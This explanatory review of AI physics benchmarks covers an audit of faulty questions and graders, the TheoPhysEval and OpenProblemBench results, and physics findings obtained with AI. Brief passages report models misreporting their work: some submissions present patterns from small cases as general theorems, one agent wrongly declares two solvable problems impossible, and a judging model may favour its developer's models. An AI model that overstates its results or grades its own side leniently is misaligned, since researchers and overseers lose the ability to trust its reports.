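| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.6% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
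| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

Poor grading can change which model appears best. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol by 20 points before the correction and trailed it by less than half a point afterwards.

Benchmark errors also become a larger share of all errors as models improve. If d is the share of faulty questions, e is the model's error rate on sound ones, and the grader always rejects its answers to faulty ones, the share of apparent errors that come from the benchmark is

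d / (d + (1 − d)e)

If 10% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, they account for 22% of the apparent errors of a model that fails 40% of the sound questions, and 69% for a model that fails only 5% of them. Faults that mattered little when models were weak can therefore cause most of the apparent errors of strong ones. Ansari and colleagues conclude that the leading models have reached this stage in physics.

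### How far dropping questions can explain the rise

The corrected scores are based on fewer questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed most of the ones that were removed. Its score could therefore rise even if it gave no additional correct answers. This effect would be largest if all of its original correct answers were to questions that remained in the set.

| Benchmark | Original score | Highest possible score from dropping questions alone | Corrected score |
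|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 30.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 17.6% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 62.2% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 41.9% | 87.5% |

On HLE-Physics, a score of 47.3% on 202 questions means about 95 correct answers. If all 95 were among the 116 questions that remained, the score on those questions would be 82%, slightly above the corrected result. Dropping questions can therefore explain the whole rise on both HLE-Physics and UGPhysics. Most of the correct answers probably came from the remaining questions, since GPT-5.6 Sol had failed each dropped HLE-Physics question in up to five attempts.

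Dropping a question that has no right answer is legitimate, and Ansari and colleagues state that the two scores are not always based on the same questions. But the rise on HLE-Physics does not show that the model could solve repaired versions of the 86 dropped questions, and it depends entirely on the reviewers having labelled those questions correctly. If 20 of the 86 were sound questions that the model could not solve, its corrected score would be about 67% instead of 78.7%.

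The reviewers found faults in 43% of the HLE-Physics questions, even though they did not examine those the model had solved. This is far above the 15.4% that the exam's makers estimated for the whole exam, and above FutureHouse's estimate of about 30% for chemistry and biology. Physics questions may be faulty more often because they depend on so many conventions, or these reviewers may have applied a stricter standard. A second group could test this by relabeling a random sample of the 86.

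On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the rise in scores came from replacing graders that rejected correct formulas, and very little came from dropping questions. Readers can check examples such as the rope tension.

CMT-Benchmark gives the best evidence about faulty questions, because the team kept 49 of the 50 problems and used the same judge before and after the repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in 122 of 200 attempts before and 171 of 196 afterwards. But a repair can also make a question easier. In the problem on the Ising model, where spins point up or down, a field h acts perpendicular to the spins' axis and a field g acts along it. The repaired version limits the statement about a symmetry-breaking transition to g = 0, so the solver no longer has to notice that g removes the symmetry.

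The repair also specifies a one-dimensional chain and how to count its bonds. This addition was necessary because the original question left solvers to guess these details. Another statement puts a special point at h = 1, which is right for a chain if the sum includes each bond once, but on a square lattice the point lies near h = 3.04. Regrading the models' old answers with the new keys, as Hu and colleagues did for SciCode, would help separate the effect of corrected keys from that of clearer questions.

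### Where CritPt's 55 extra points came from

Repaired questions cannot explain all of GPT-5.6 Sol's rise on CritPt from 32.3% to 87.5%. The original score is equivalent to solving 22.6 challenges on every attempt and the corrected score to solving 47.3, a gain of 24.7. Even if the model had failed all 19 repaired challenges before the repairs and solved them all afterwards, the other 35 would have to account for a gain of between five and six challenges, or about 10 points.

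This calculation already counts all 14 unreviewed challenges as failures in the original test, so they cannot explain the rest. At least 10 points must therefore come from other differences between the two tests, and probably more, since GPT-5.6 Sol may have answered some of the faulty questions as intended.

Some of the rise is probably due to tools. Artificial Analysis ran the original test without an agent harness, whereas in the audit GPT-5.6 Sol worked in Codex and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, where models can write and run programs. Access to code had nearly doubled GPT-5's score on CritPt in 2025. On HLE-Physics and CMT-Benchmark, both models had tools before and after the corrections, so tool access does not affect those comparisons.

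Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in either test, but its CritPt score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. Even if all its original correct answers had been to the 54 challenges that remained, its original score on those challenges would have been only 23%. Changes to the questions, keys or grading therefore made a large difference.

CritPt's official answer keys are private, so the reviewers solved the challenges themselves and compared the models' answers with their own. A model judge replaced the official server's grading program, and it may be more lenient about the form or precision of an answer. Some official keys were probably wrong, since the benchmark's makers later corrected errors in CritPt v2.

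The reviewers' keys could also favor the models. A reviewer has a reason to recheck a calculation when the model's answer differs, but not when both have made the same mistake. Using AI tools to derive a key could make shared mistakes more common. The team could test its keys by submitting them to the official server, which returns the percentage that match.

Ansari and colleagues reply that the official answer keys were unavailable, so they derived their own, which the experts were responsible for verifying. They also point to Anthropic's separate correction of CritPt, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4%. That score is close to 87.5% partly by luck, because the test used different corrected questions and a different judge, but two groups of experts found that the original scores were far too low.

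The 54 remaining challenges are not a random sample, because reviewers chose problems that matched their expertise. Fields poorly represented at Yale may be missing, and the missing problems could be harder or easier than the rest. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the 14 unreviewed challenges, its score over these and the 54 corrected ones would still be 69%, more than double the original figure.

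### Errors that the audit could not find

In the four sets where reviewers saw only failures, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 252 questions that nobody checked. A grader may have accepted a wrong answer, or the model may have matched a wrong key. If 5% of those answers were wrong, they would add about 13 model errors to the 12 that reviewers found. Ansari and colleagues limited the review to failures to reduce the work for experts, so almost every error they could find had lowered the score.

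Choosing which questions to review based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures can also affect comparisons between models. A faulty question stayed in the set if GPT-5.6 Sol happened to give the expected answer, and another model could then lose a point for giving the right one. On UGPhysics, GPT-5.6 Sol trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.5 points before the correction and led by 1.2 points afterwards. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but this way of choosing questions favors GPT-5.6 Sol.

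The reviewers also rarely saw the model's occasional mistakes. On HLE-Physics, a question did not count as a failure if GPT-5.6 Sol solved it once in up to five attempts. The audit found only eight model errors there, yet in the corrected test the model gave 99 wrong answers in 464 attempts, or 21%. Some of these may be further grader or benchmark errors. The rest are the model's mistakes on questions it can often solve.

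The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) compares an original CritPt score of about 32% with a corrected score of 94.4%. The 94.4% is pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct. Artificial Analysis, which reported the 32%, averages over all attempts, so the comparable corrected score is 87.5%.

By the more generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol failed only 26 of the 462 remaining questions across all six sets. This supports the claim by Ansari and colleagues that the leading models can now solve almost any closed-ended problem of the kind found in physics problem sets. Their description of the benchmarks as nearly saturated fits some sets better than others. The three models score within 5 points of one another on PHYBench and UGPhysics, but the corrected CritPt still separates them clearly, with scores from 54.6%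 to 87.5%.

Sous expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. He told The News International that it is "not clear yet" whether AI can carry out research from start to finish. His group's agents have not fully solved any of the open physics problems they tried.

### A mistake that remained after correction

Models still made mistakes on the corrected questions. Ansari and colleagues describe one from CritPt's challenge 18, where GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked cases that the problem allows.

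In this challenge, two tiny particles float in separate laser beams a distance d₀ apart. Each scatters light onto the other, which produces forces between them. The task is to derive two constants, k₁ and k₂, that describe these forces. They depend on the polarizabilities α₁ and α₂, which measure how strongly each particle responds to the light. If k is the wave number of the light and φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases of the beams, the reviewer's answer has the form

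k₁ ∝ Re[α₁α₂ exp(ikd₀)] · cos(φ₁ − φ₂)

k₂ ∝ Im[α₁α₂ exp(ikd₀)] · sin(φ₁ − φ₂)

In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Re[α₁α₂ exp(ikd₀)] with α₁α₂ cos(kd₀), and the imaginary part with α₁α₂ sin(kd₀). This is correct only if the product of the polarizabilities, α₁α₂, is real. A particle's response can lag behind the light, which gives this product a phase β. The correct expressions then contain cos(kd₀ + β) and sin(kd₀ + β).

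If the particles are a whole number of wavelengths apart, sin(kd₀) is zero, and so is the model's k₂. But with a phase β of only 0.1 radians, the true k₂ is about a tenth of the largest value it could have at that distance.

Unlike the Kitaev problem, this problem has a definite answer without further assumptions, since the general formula also covers the case of real polarizability. "Model error" is therefore the better label, although it depends on a judgment about what a careful solver should assume. A specialist might still defend the model because the problem calls the particles dielectric, and physicists often treat the polarizability of a small, transparent dielectric particle as real.

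Some of the original answer keys contain similar mistakes. A UGPhysics question describes a particle on a spring with friction. At a critical amount of friction, the particle settles as fast as possible without overshooting. The question is whether it can ever return to equilibrium sooner with less friction. The key's answer is "no", but that answers a different question, whether the particle can settle sooner without overshooting. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered "yes". When released from rest, a particle with critical friction approaches equilibrium but never reaches it, while one with less friction passes through it in a finite time.

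The original key to the Ising problem wrongly listed as true a statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected. The statement was that, at h = 10 and g = 1, the average product of two spins' z components falls exponentially to zero as the distance between them grows. That result holds when g = 0, but a field of g = 1 tilts every spin slightly toward z, giving it a z component of about a tenth of its full length if the neighbors' influence is ignored. The average product therefore levels off near 0.01, and only its difference from that value falls exponentially.

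## TheoPhysEval: fifty unpublished calculations given to agents with tools

The audit by Ansari and colleagues repaired problems that physicists had written to test earlier models. A month later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 new research-level problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could run code and search the web. In February 2025, Chung and colleagues had described their own research-level problems as still mostly unsolved.

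### How the physicists chose the problems

Thirty-two physicists contributed problems from 11 areas, including quantum field theory, gravitation, electronic structure and biological physics. Each problem had to relate to current research, and its answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. Some contributors used results from their notes that they had never bothered to publish. More often, they changed a condition in one of their recent papers and adapted their existing calculation. Anyone else first has to find the paper, understand it and rebuild the calculation. Supervisors often give tasks like this to new graduate students.

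Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert without AI could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that experts in neighboring specialties would need considerably longer. They call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques produce a new but not groundbreaking result. The set leaves out important open problems and results that contributors planned to publish soon.

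The organisers asked contributors for the hardest problems they could think of. Unlike Humanity's Last Exam and CMT-Benchmark, TheoPhysEval did not reject problems because a model could solve them.

Each agent worked on a realistic track, where it could run code and search the web as a physicist's assistant would, and an isolated track, where it could only run code. The agents had eight hours for most problems and no limit on cost.

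### Turning formulas into numbers

Many answers in theoretical physics are formulas, and earlier benchmarks showed that programs and model judges often fail to recognise when two formulas are equivalent. Chandra and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the agents values for the physical quantities and asking for a number. They also supplied some irrelevant quantities.

One contributor's question concerns axions, hypothetical light particles that could make up dark matter. The original task was to find a formula for the rate at which axions turn into photons by scattering off the electrons in a solid. The formula depends on the solid's dielectric function ε, which describes how the electrons respond to electric fields. The organisers then added a specific response,

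Im(−1/ε) = (π/2) ω_p δ(ω − ω_p), with ω_p = 16.6 electronvolts

and asked for the rate at two axion masses, 25 and 15 electronvolts, in units where the speed of light is 1. The delta function δ means that the electrons can absorb energy only in portions of 16.6 electronvolts. The heavier axion can supply this and leave 8.4 electronvolts for the photon. The lighter one can't, since its energy of motion adds less than a hundred-thousandth of an electronvolt, so its rate is zero. The first number tests the whole formula, including its factors of 2 and π, and the second tests whether the solver noticed the threshold.

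A numerical answer can still depend on a convention that the prompt leaves out. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two prompts that did not fully specify a convention. One required agents to derive a series for π from a formula with an adjustable whole number N, but did not give N. The answer key now accepts the results for N = 1 and N = 2, the values that agents had chosen. A person would need to check any answer based on another defensible choice.

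Some answers are also easier to guess than a long decimal. The answer to one problem is the number of independent terms in an expression, and three others require determining whether two theories are equivalent and the minimum number of steps connecting them.

### The Page time of a black string

One published example is two sentences long and requires a lot of specialist knowledge. It describes a black string with two branes in AdS₄, and the agent must find the Page time when the temperature is 1/(2π).

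AdS₄ is four-dimensional anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime with a boundary at infinity. Physicists study it because its gravity is equivalent to a theory without gravity in fewer dimensions. The branes are two surfaces where the space ends. They form a wedge and meet on the boundary at a place called the defect. The black string is an elongated black hole that reaches from one brane to the other. Its horizon separates two outside regions, each with its own defect.

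The Page time concerns entanglement entropy, a measure of how strongly two parts of a quantum system are linked. Here the two parts belong to the theory on the defects, and the entropy is proportional to the area of the smaller of two candidates:

- The Hartman–Maldacena surface runs from one defect through the interior of the black string to the other. Its area grows with time.
- An island surface runs from a defect to a brane, and its area stays constant. There is one on each side of the horizon, so the two areas count together.

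At first the Hartman–Maldacena surface has a smaller area than the island surfaces, and the entropy rises. Once its area exceeds theirs, the island surfaces determine the entropy, which then stays constant. This switch happens at the Page time, and the graph of the entropy over time is the Page curve.

To solve the problem, a physicist would probably start with Geng, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Information Transfer with a Gravitating Bath*, who did most of their numerical work in five dimensions. They describe an island surface by its distance u from the defect at each angle μ, measured from the boundary. Its area is

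A = ∫ √(u² + u′²/h) / (u sin μ)^(d−1) dμ, with h = 1 − (u/u_h)^(d−1)

where u′ is the slope of u and u_h marks the horizon. In five dimensions d is 4, and in four dimensions it is 3, so both powers fall from 3 to 2. The relation between horizon and temperature T changes too:

T = (d − 1) / (4π u_h)

At a temperature of 1/(2π), the horizon is at u_h = 1 in four dimensions, but would be at 1.5 in five.

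Minimising the area gives a differential equation for u. The island surface has to meet the brane at a right angle and end at the defect, where u = 0. Some terms of the equation become infinite there, which makes this a singular boundary-value problem. The solver can use a series expansion close to the defect and shooting everywhere else. Shooting means guessing where the surface touches the brane, integrating the equation from there, and adjusting the guess until the surface ends at the defect. Wrong guesses send the surface into one of the branes. The correct starting point is u ≈ 0.95, just outside the horizon.

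At time zero, the two island surfaces together are larger than the Hartman–Maldacena surface by about 4.96, in units of the AdS radius and per unit length along the horizon. The Hartman–Maldacena surface grows slowly at first and then at a steady rate. If the clocks at both defects run forward together, it has grown by about t − 0.53 at late times t. The areas are therefore equal when

t − 0.53 ≈ 4.96, so t ≈ 5.5

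The four-dimensional case also allows an independent check, because a four-dimensional black string has the same local geometry as empty AdS₄, and the extra symmetry reduces the boundary-value problem to ordinary integrals.

The prompt misleadingly puts each brane at an angle of π/10, or 18°, "from the vertical", whereas Geng and colleagues measure the angle from the boundary, which is horizontal in their diagrams. They found that island surfaces do not exist above a critical angle, about 37° in four dimensions. Branes 18° from the vertical would be 72° from the boundary, so the kind of solution the problem asks for would not exist. A solver who knows this can infer that the 18° must be measured from the boundary.

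Suvrat Raju, who co-wrote the original paper and coordinated the benchmark, needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that few other experts could have solved the problem before modern agents existed, and that those few would have needed several days.

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 solved the problem on both tracks. Astra's attempts cost $1.78 with the web and $1.10 without. With the web, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 copied formulas from the original paper that hold only in five dimensions. Without the web, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek minimised the length of a curve instead of the area of a surface, which amounts to using a power of 1 instead of 2 in the formula for A. DeepSeek also failed with the web, after using 152 million tokens. That attempt cost $6.38, more than DeepSeek's cost for any other problem on that track.

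### Scores and costs

| Agent | Solved with web | Solved without web | Cost with web | Cost without web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 | $95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 | $275 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 | $90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 | $36 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 | $371 |

The costs are totals for all 50 problems at public prices. With web access, Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. GLM's costs are notional, because the organisers had a subscription and paid only $180 for both tracks. Opus cost about twice as much as Astra, mainly because it used nearly six times as many tokens.

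Each agent ran only once on each track, so small differences in the table may be chance. With web access, Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, plus three more. If the two were equally good, three differences would all favor the same agent a quarter of the time. Astra's score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 90%.

The problems also vary widely in difficulty. All five agents solved ten of them on both tracks. One of these ten concerns a simulated fluid under shear, in which a thermostat term α keeps the kinetic energy constant. For one stage of the simulation's update, the solver has to derive how α changes with time. If α starts at C₀ and initially changes at a rate of C₁, the result is

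α(t) = (C₀ + Bt) / (1 + 2C₀t + Bt²), with B = C₁ + 2C₀²

For C₀ = 0.75 and C₁ = 0.25, B is 1.375, and the answer at t = 2 is 3.5/9.5, or about 0.368. Astra solved this for less than 50 cents on each track.

Opus made more subtle errors than the weaker agents. On a problem about particles moving around a pair of vortices, Opus with web access found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting conditions instead of those in the prompt. Without web access, it had only the prompt's conditions and solved the problem. On a quantum field theory problem, it gave no answer with web access because it repeatedly reached its output limit, but it succeeded without web access.

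The scores are much higher than those on the original CritPt, although Chandra and colleagues consider their problems more advanced on average. They suggest that inaccurate grading on other benchmarks may explain part of the difference, which fits the results of the audit. The agents' access to tools probably explains some of it too.

### What the agents had memorised

Web access hardly changed the totals. The five agents together succeeded in 177 of 250 attempts with the web and 174 without it. Many problems depend on formulas that the prompt does not supply, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

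Individual results differed between the two tracks more than the totals show. Agents solved a problem only with the web in 22 cases and only without it in 19. Some of these 41 differences must be due to chance, and some are not independent of each other. GLM did better without the web largely because of four linked problems, in which each calculation builds on the previous one. The organisers had supplied key papers for these problems on both tracks. With the web, GLM made an early sign error and failed all four, but without it, GLM solved them all.

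Astra solved three problems with web access that it failed without it. It may have failed them because it stopped too early, not because it lacked the literature. Without the web, it used between one-twelfth and one-sixth as many tokens on these problems, a larger drop than on any other problem, and it wrongly declared two of them impossible.

A small gap between the tracks is therefore weak evidence of memorisation by itself. Many prompts contain all the necessary equations, and an agent may be able to derive others. Individual problems give better evidence. One asks for the lowest frequencies of a field in a spacetime from a 2016 paper by Bena and colleagues. The prompt cites the paper and gives values for parameters such as k, m and n, but does not write out the spacetime's metric or explain what the parameters mean. A physicist would have to look these up before starting. Astra and Opus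 solved the problem without web access, so they must have remembered the notation and probably the metric. DeepSeek solved it only with web access.

Recalling published formulas does not make the test invalid, since physicists also use them, but memorised answers would be a problem. The answers were unpublished as far as the organisers knew, but some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that information leaked to the models' developers.

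The agents could run code on both tracks, so the comparison measures only the effect of web access. Being able to run code may matter more for such calculations than access to the literature, since tools helped four of the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested on PHYRD's Discover problems.

### The one problem no agent solved

The remaining problem shows a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. The equation must be an autonomous differential equation, meaning that its rule does not change with time. It can have at most five terms, no derivative above first order, and only round coefficients between −1,000 and 1,000. The contributor's solution is

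f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

Here D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, which extend differentiation to orders between 0 and 1 and depend on all the function's values since t = 0. The term f(t − 1) is the value of the function one unit of time earlier. Before t = 0 the function is −1.1, so for the first unit of time the last two terms sum to 500 × (−1.1) + 550 = 0. After that, the delayed term takes its values from the curve itself.

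Most physicists who read "differential equation" would not think of fractional derivatives and delays. An equation with fractional derivatives that start from a fixed time is also arguably not autonomous, because their effect depends on how long ago the process began. By the audit's standards, reviewers might have labelled this problem a benchmark error, in which case Astra solved every problem without an error.

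Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may seem unfair, but argue that researchers also have to find the process behind imprecise data, and sometimes relax their initial assumptions to do so. The grading was lenient, since any equation that fitted the curve well would have passed. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional and delay terms but did not search thoroughly enough to find the coefficients, so its failure was partly a lack of persistence. A physicist with real data would usually know something about the system that produced it, which would narrow the search.

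### Answer keys corrected after Astra disagreed

The organisers first thought that Astra had failed several other problems. They consulted the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

Correcting keys in this way removes errors, but it can also favor the model, as with the keys that reviewers derived for CritPt. Contributors recheck a key only when Astra's answer disagrees with it, so if both contain the same mistake, perhaps because the contributor used AI, Astra's answer is still marked correct. Contributors who know Astra's answer may also stop checking as soon as their own result matches it.

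The rechecking partly answers this objection. The contributors are specialists, and they corrected errors in their own derivations instead of adopting the model's number. Most of the answers are also too precise for two calculations to agree by accident.

Opus provides further support, having reached the accepted answer on at least one track for 48 of the 49 problems that Astra solved. The exception is the series for π, whose prompt left out the value of N. Two models from different companies could still share a mistake that is common in the literature. To test for this, the organisers could ask other physicists to solve a random sample of the problems without seeing any model's answer.

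The choice of problems limits how widely the results apply. The organisers invited experts they knew, and a quarter of the contributors work at Raju's institute, the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences. Some fields also produce hard calculations with checkable answers more readily than others, so the set has seven problems in quantum field theory but only two in particle physics. Several problems are closely related, such as three about the same kind of duality between theories and two about the same scattering process with three photons. The 50 results therefore provide less information than results from 50 unrelated problems would.

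Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations, though not at choosing which calculations to do. No physicists took the test under the same conditions, so there is no human score to compare with Astra's. The errors in the answer keys allow a rough comparison. In their first solutions, the contributors made mistakes on several problems from their own specialties, whereas Astra missed one problem across all 11 areas.

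## OpenProblemBench: questions whose answers nobody knows

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, but a physicist had already solved each of them. The solver can therefore infer that an answer exists, that it has the requested form, and that known techniques lead to it. Someone working on an open problem does not know whether a conjecture is true, which approach will work, or whether a proof that looks complete still has a gap. A test with an answer key removes most of this uncertainty, so it can measure how well a model calculates but not how well it makes discoveries.

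In *OpenProblemBench* (October 2026), Li, Hu and colleagues collected 82 unresolved problems from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. They searched later papers for solutions and kept the problems for which they found none. They also favored problems for which others could check a proposed solution fairly clearly, for example by testing a counterexample against the stated assumptions or repeating a key calculation. The oldest problem is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, and one of the newest comes from a 2025 paper.

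Models receive the problem, its background and the progress so far. They have up to 12 hours and can run code but not search the web. Each model submits one solution per problem, and four models then judge it without an answer key.

### One problem and its assessment

One of the physics problems grew out of the study of ice. Each oxygen atom in ice is linked to four other oxygen atoms, with one hydrogen atom on each link. Two of these hydrogen atoms sit closer to the oxygen atom, and the other two sit closer to its neighbors. If an arrow on each link points toward the oxygen atom nearer the hydrogen, two arrows point into every oxygen atom and two point out. Many arrangements satisfy this rule, and their number determines the residual entropy, the disorder that remains in ice near absolute zero.

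The general problem concerns any network of n points with d links each, where d is even and half the arrows at every point must point inward. Linus Pauling's estimate treats the points as independent. There are 2^(nd/2) ways to direct all the arrows, and a share C(d, d/2)/2^d of the possibilities at one point is balanced, so the number of valid arrangements is roughly

2^(nd/2) · [C(d, d/2) / 2^d]ⁿ

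Taking the logarithm and dividing by n gives the entropy per point:

ρ ≈ log C(d, d/2) − (d/2) log 2

For d = 4 the estimate is log 1.5, or about 0.405, while the exact value for a large square lattice is about 0.432. The estimate is slightly off because neighboring points share a link and so are not independent. The open question was whether the error always vanishes as d grows, however large the network is. Earlier proofs needed extra assumptions about the network's structure.

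Astra's notes record several approaches that it dropped because their errors did not shrink or because they covered only special cases. Its final proof uses an integral. If each point j has an angle θⱼ, the exact number of arrangements is

(1/2π)ⁿ ∫ Π 2cos(θⱼ − θₖ) dθ

where the product runs over all links. Integrating over the angles cancels every arrangement with an unbalanced point. Astra separated out a small set of exceptional directions in the space of angles and bounded the rest of the integral. It concluded that the error is at most a constant times

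(log d / d)^(1/3)

This expression falls from 0.19 at d = 1,000 to 0.024 at d = 1,000,000. It does not contain n, so the result holds for networks of every size.

Each judge first lists what a solution has to establish. In this case, it needs a bound that holds for all such networks without further assumptions, does not depend on n, and goes to zero. The judge then checks the decisive steps and may repeat calculations, but must not fill in missing steps. It labels the submission solved, partial or unsolved, and rates partial progress as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough.

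All four judges labelled Astra's proof "solved". Qwen3.8-Max proved the result only for networks below a size that is enormous but depends on d. As a judge, it rated its own attempt "nontrivial partial progress". Kimi K3 reduced the problem for one family of networks to an estimate it could not prove, and Qwen gave this attempt the same rating.

### Scores and agreement between judges

The table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge considered solved. The last column averages the four judges' solve rates.

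| Solver | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.4% |

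Astra leads under every judge, and the full-size open models (Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) average 5.5% to 6.7%. The size of Astra's lead depends on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also an OpenAI model, accepted 15 of Astra's solutions and two of Qwen's, while GLM-5.3 accepted nine of Astra's and seven of Qwen's. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted every Astra solution that any other judge accepted, but it was the strictest judge of models from other companies. It may favor OpenAI's models, or it may be better at finding gaps in weak proofs. Without this judge, Astra's average is 12.6% and Qwen's is 8.1%.

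The four judges agreed on eight of Astra's 15 accepted solutions and split on the other seven. Li and colleagues compared the problem statements with the source papers, but they read six models' solutions and the judges' reports for only ten problems. Independent experts have not reviewed the solutions, and all four judges can miss the same gap. One of Kimi K3's attempts shows how this can happen. The model wrote a counting program and a second program to check the first, but both used the same wrong convention, so their results matched. A separate mathematical identity exposed the error.

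The judges also noted overstated results, such as a pattern found in small cases but presented as a general theorem. Qwen found overstatements in four of Astra's 82 submissions and 54 of Kimi K3's. For a researcher with no answer key, a partial result presented as partial is much easier to use than a false claim of a complete proof.

Li and colleagues break down the results by field only for Qwen's judgments. According to those judgments, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems and one of the 46 mathematics problems, and no other model solved any in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the choice of problems. The mathematics set includes famous conjectures such as Goldbach's and Collatz's, while many physics problems extend a particular construction from a recent paper. The physics problems are also unusually mathematical. Twenty-one of the 36 concern statistical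 mechanics and exactly solvable models, and the ice problem is a counting problem that a mathematician could solve without knowing any physics.

### The Yale trial

Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agent systems. Similar systems had already succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics, but in physics the agents made "considerably less progress" and did not fully solve any of the problems.

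The two results may be compatible, because OpenProblemBench selects physics problems with clear mathematical goals, whereas an open problem in physics can also require deciding what to include in a model and which approximations to trust. But the Yale group describes its trial in only a few lines of its conclusion, without naming the problems or defining progress. The agents may also have done worse because they were designed for proofs, or because the physics problems were harder. The trial is therefore some evidence that success in mathematics does not automatically carry over to physics, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is.

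### Three results that physicists obtained with AI

Models have nevertheless contributed to new results in theoretical physics, with people doing different parts of the work in each case.

**Gluon amplitudes.** Gluons carry the strong force between quarks. A scattering amplitude determines the probability of a collision. Each gluon in the collision has a plus or minus helicity, which describes its spin relative to its motion. Physicists often assumed that the simplest contribution to the amplitude, called tree level, is zero if only one gluon has minus helicity. A nonzero result for n gluons would need more factors of momentum than the n − 2 that the diagrams can supply.

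Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, describe an exception. The usual argument depends on a mathematical choice that is impossible when the gluons' momenta are aligned in a special "half-collinear" way. Such momenta are possible with complex numbers or in a spacetime with two time dimensions. The physicists derived a rule for building up these amplitudes and wrote out the cases with up to six gluons. For four gluons, the amplitude is, apart from standard factors,

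A = ½ (s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄)

where each s is 1 or −1 depending on two of the momenta, so A is −1, 0 or 1. With six gluons the formula already has 32 terms.

GPT-5.2 Pro then conjectured a simple formula for any number of gluons in the special case where one gluon decays into all the others. An internal OpenAI model proved it, and the physicists checked it by hand. People had supplied the question, the exception and the small cases.

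The result has led to further work, including an extension to gravity in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). The usual rule still holds for general momenta. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) confirms that these amplitudes vanish for four or more particles, except in the half-collinear case.

Cosmic strings are hypothetical thin defects left over from the early universe. A loop of string would emit gravitational waves at multiples of a basic frequency, and the power at the Nth multiple depends on a difficult integral. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a physicist used GPT-5 Pro to solve a special case of this integral and named as the next step the general case, where the angle α between two parts of the loop is arbitrary.

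Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, gave this general case to Google's Gemini Deep Think. They supplied the integral and a program that compared each proposed formula with numerical values. The system explored about 600 candidates, and the program rejected more than 80% of them. When the model had found one method, the researchers told it not to use that method again, and in this way it found six. The best of them deals with the function

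f(t) = [1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(Nπt)] / (1 − t²)

whose denominator vanishes at t = 1 and t = −1. Gemini expanded f in Gegenbauer polynomials. Finding each coefficient involves multiplying f by 1 − t², which cancels the denominator and leaves an integral with a known solution.

A researcher then passed the results to a larger version of the model, which corrected an error in another method and turned an infinite sum into a finite formula. The researchers also asked for an approximation for large N, then for the next term when the first attempt was not accurate enough. The numerical comparison was useful because one line of the published derivation is too large by a factor of two, although the final approximation is correct.

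The same three researchers called the integral "a roadblock in theoretical astrophysics" in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), but in their own paper they do not claim that the problem has deep significance for theoretical physics.

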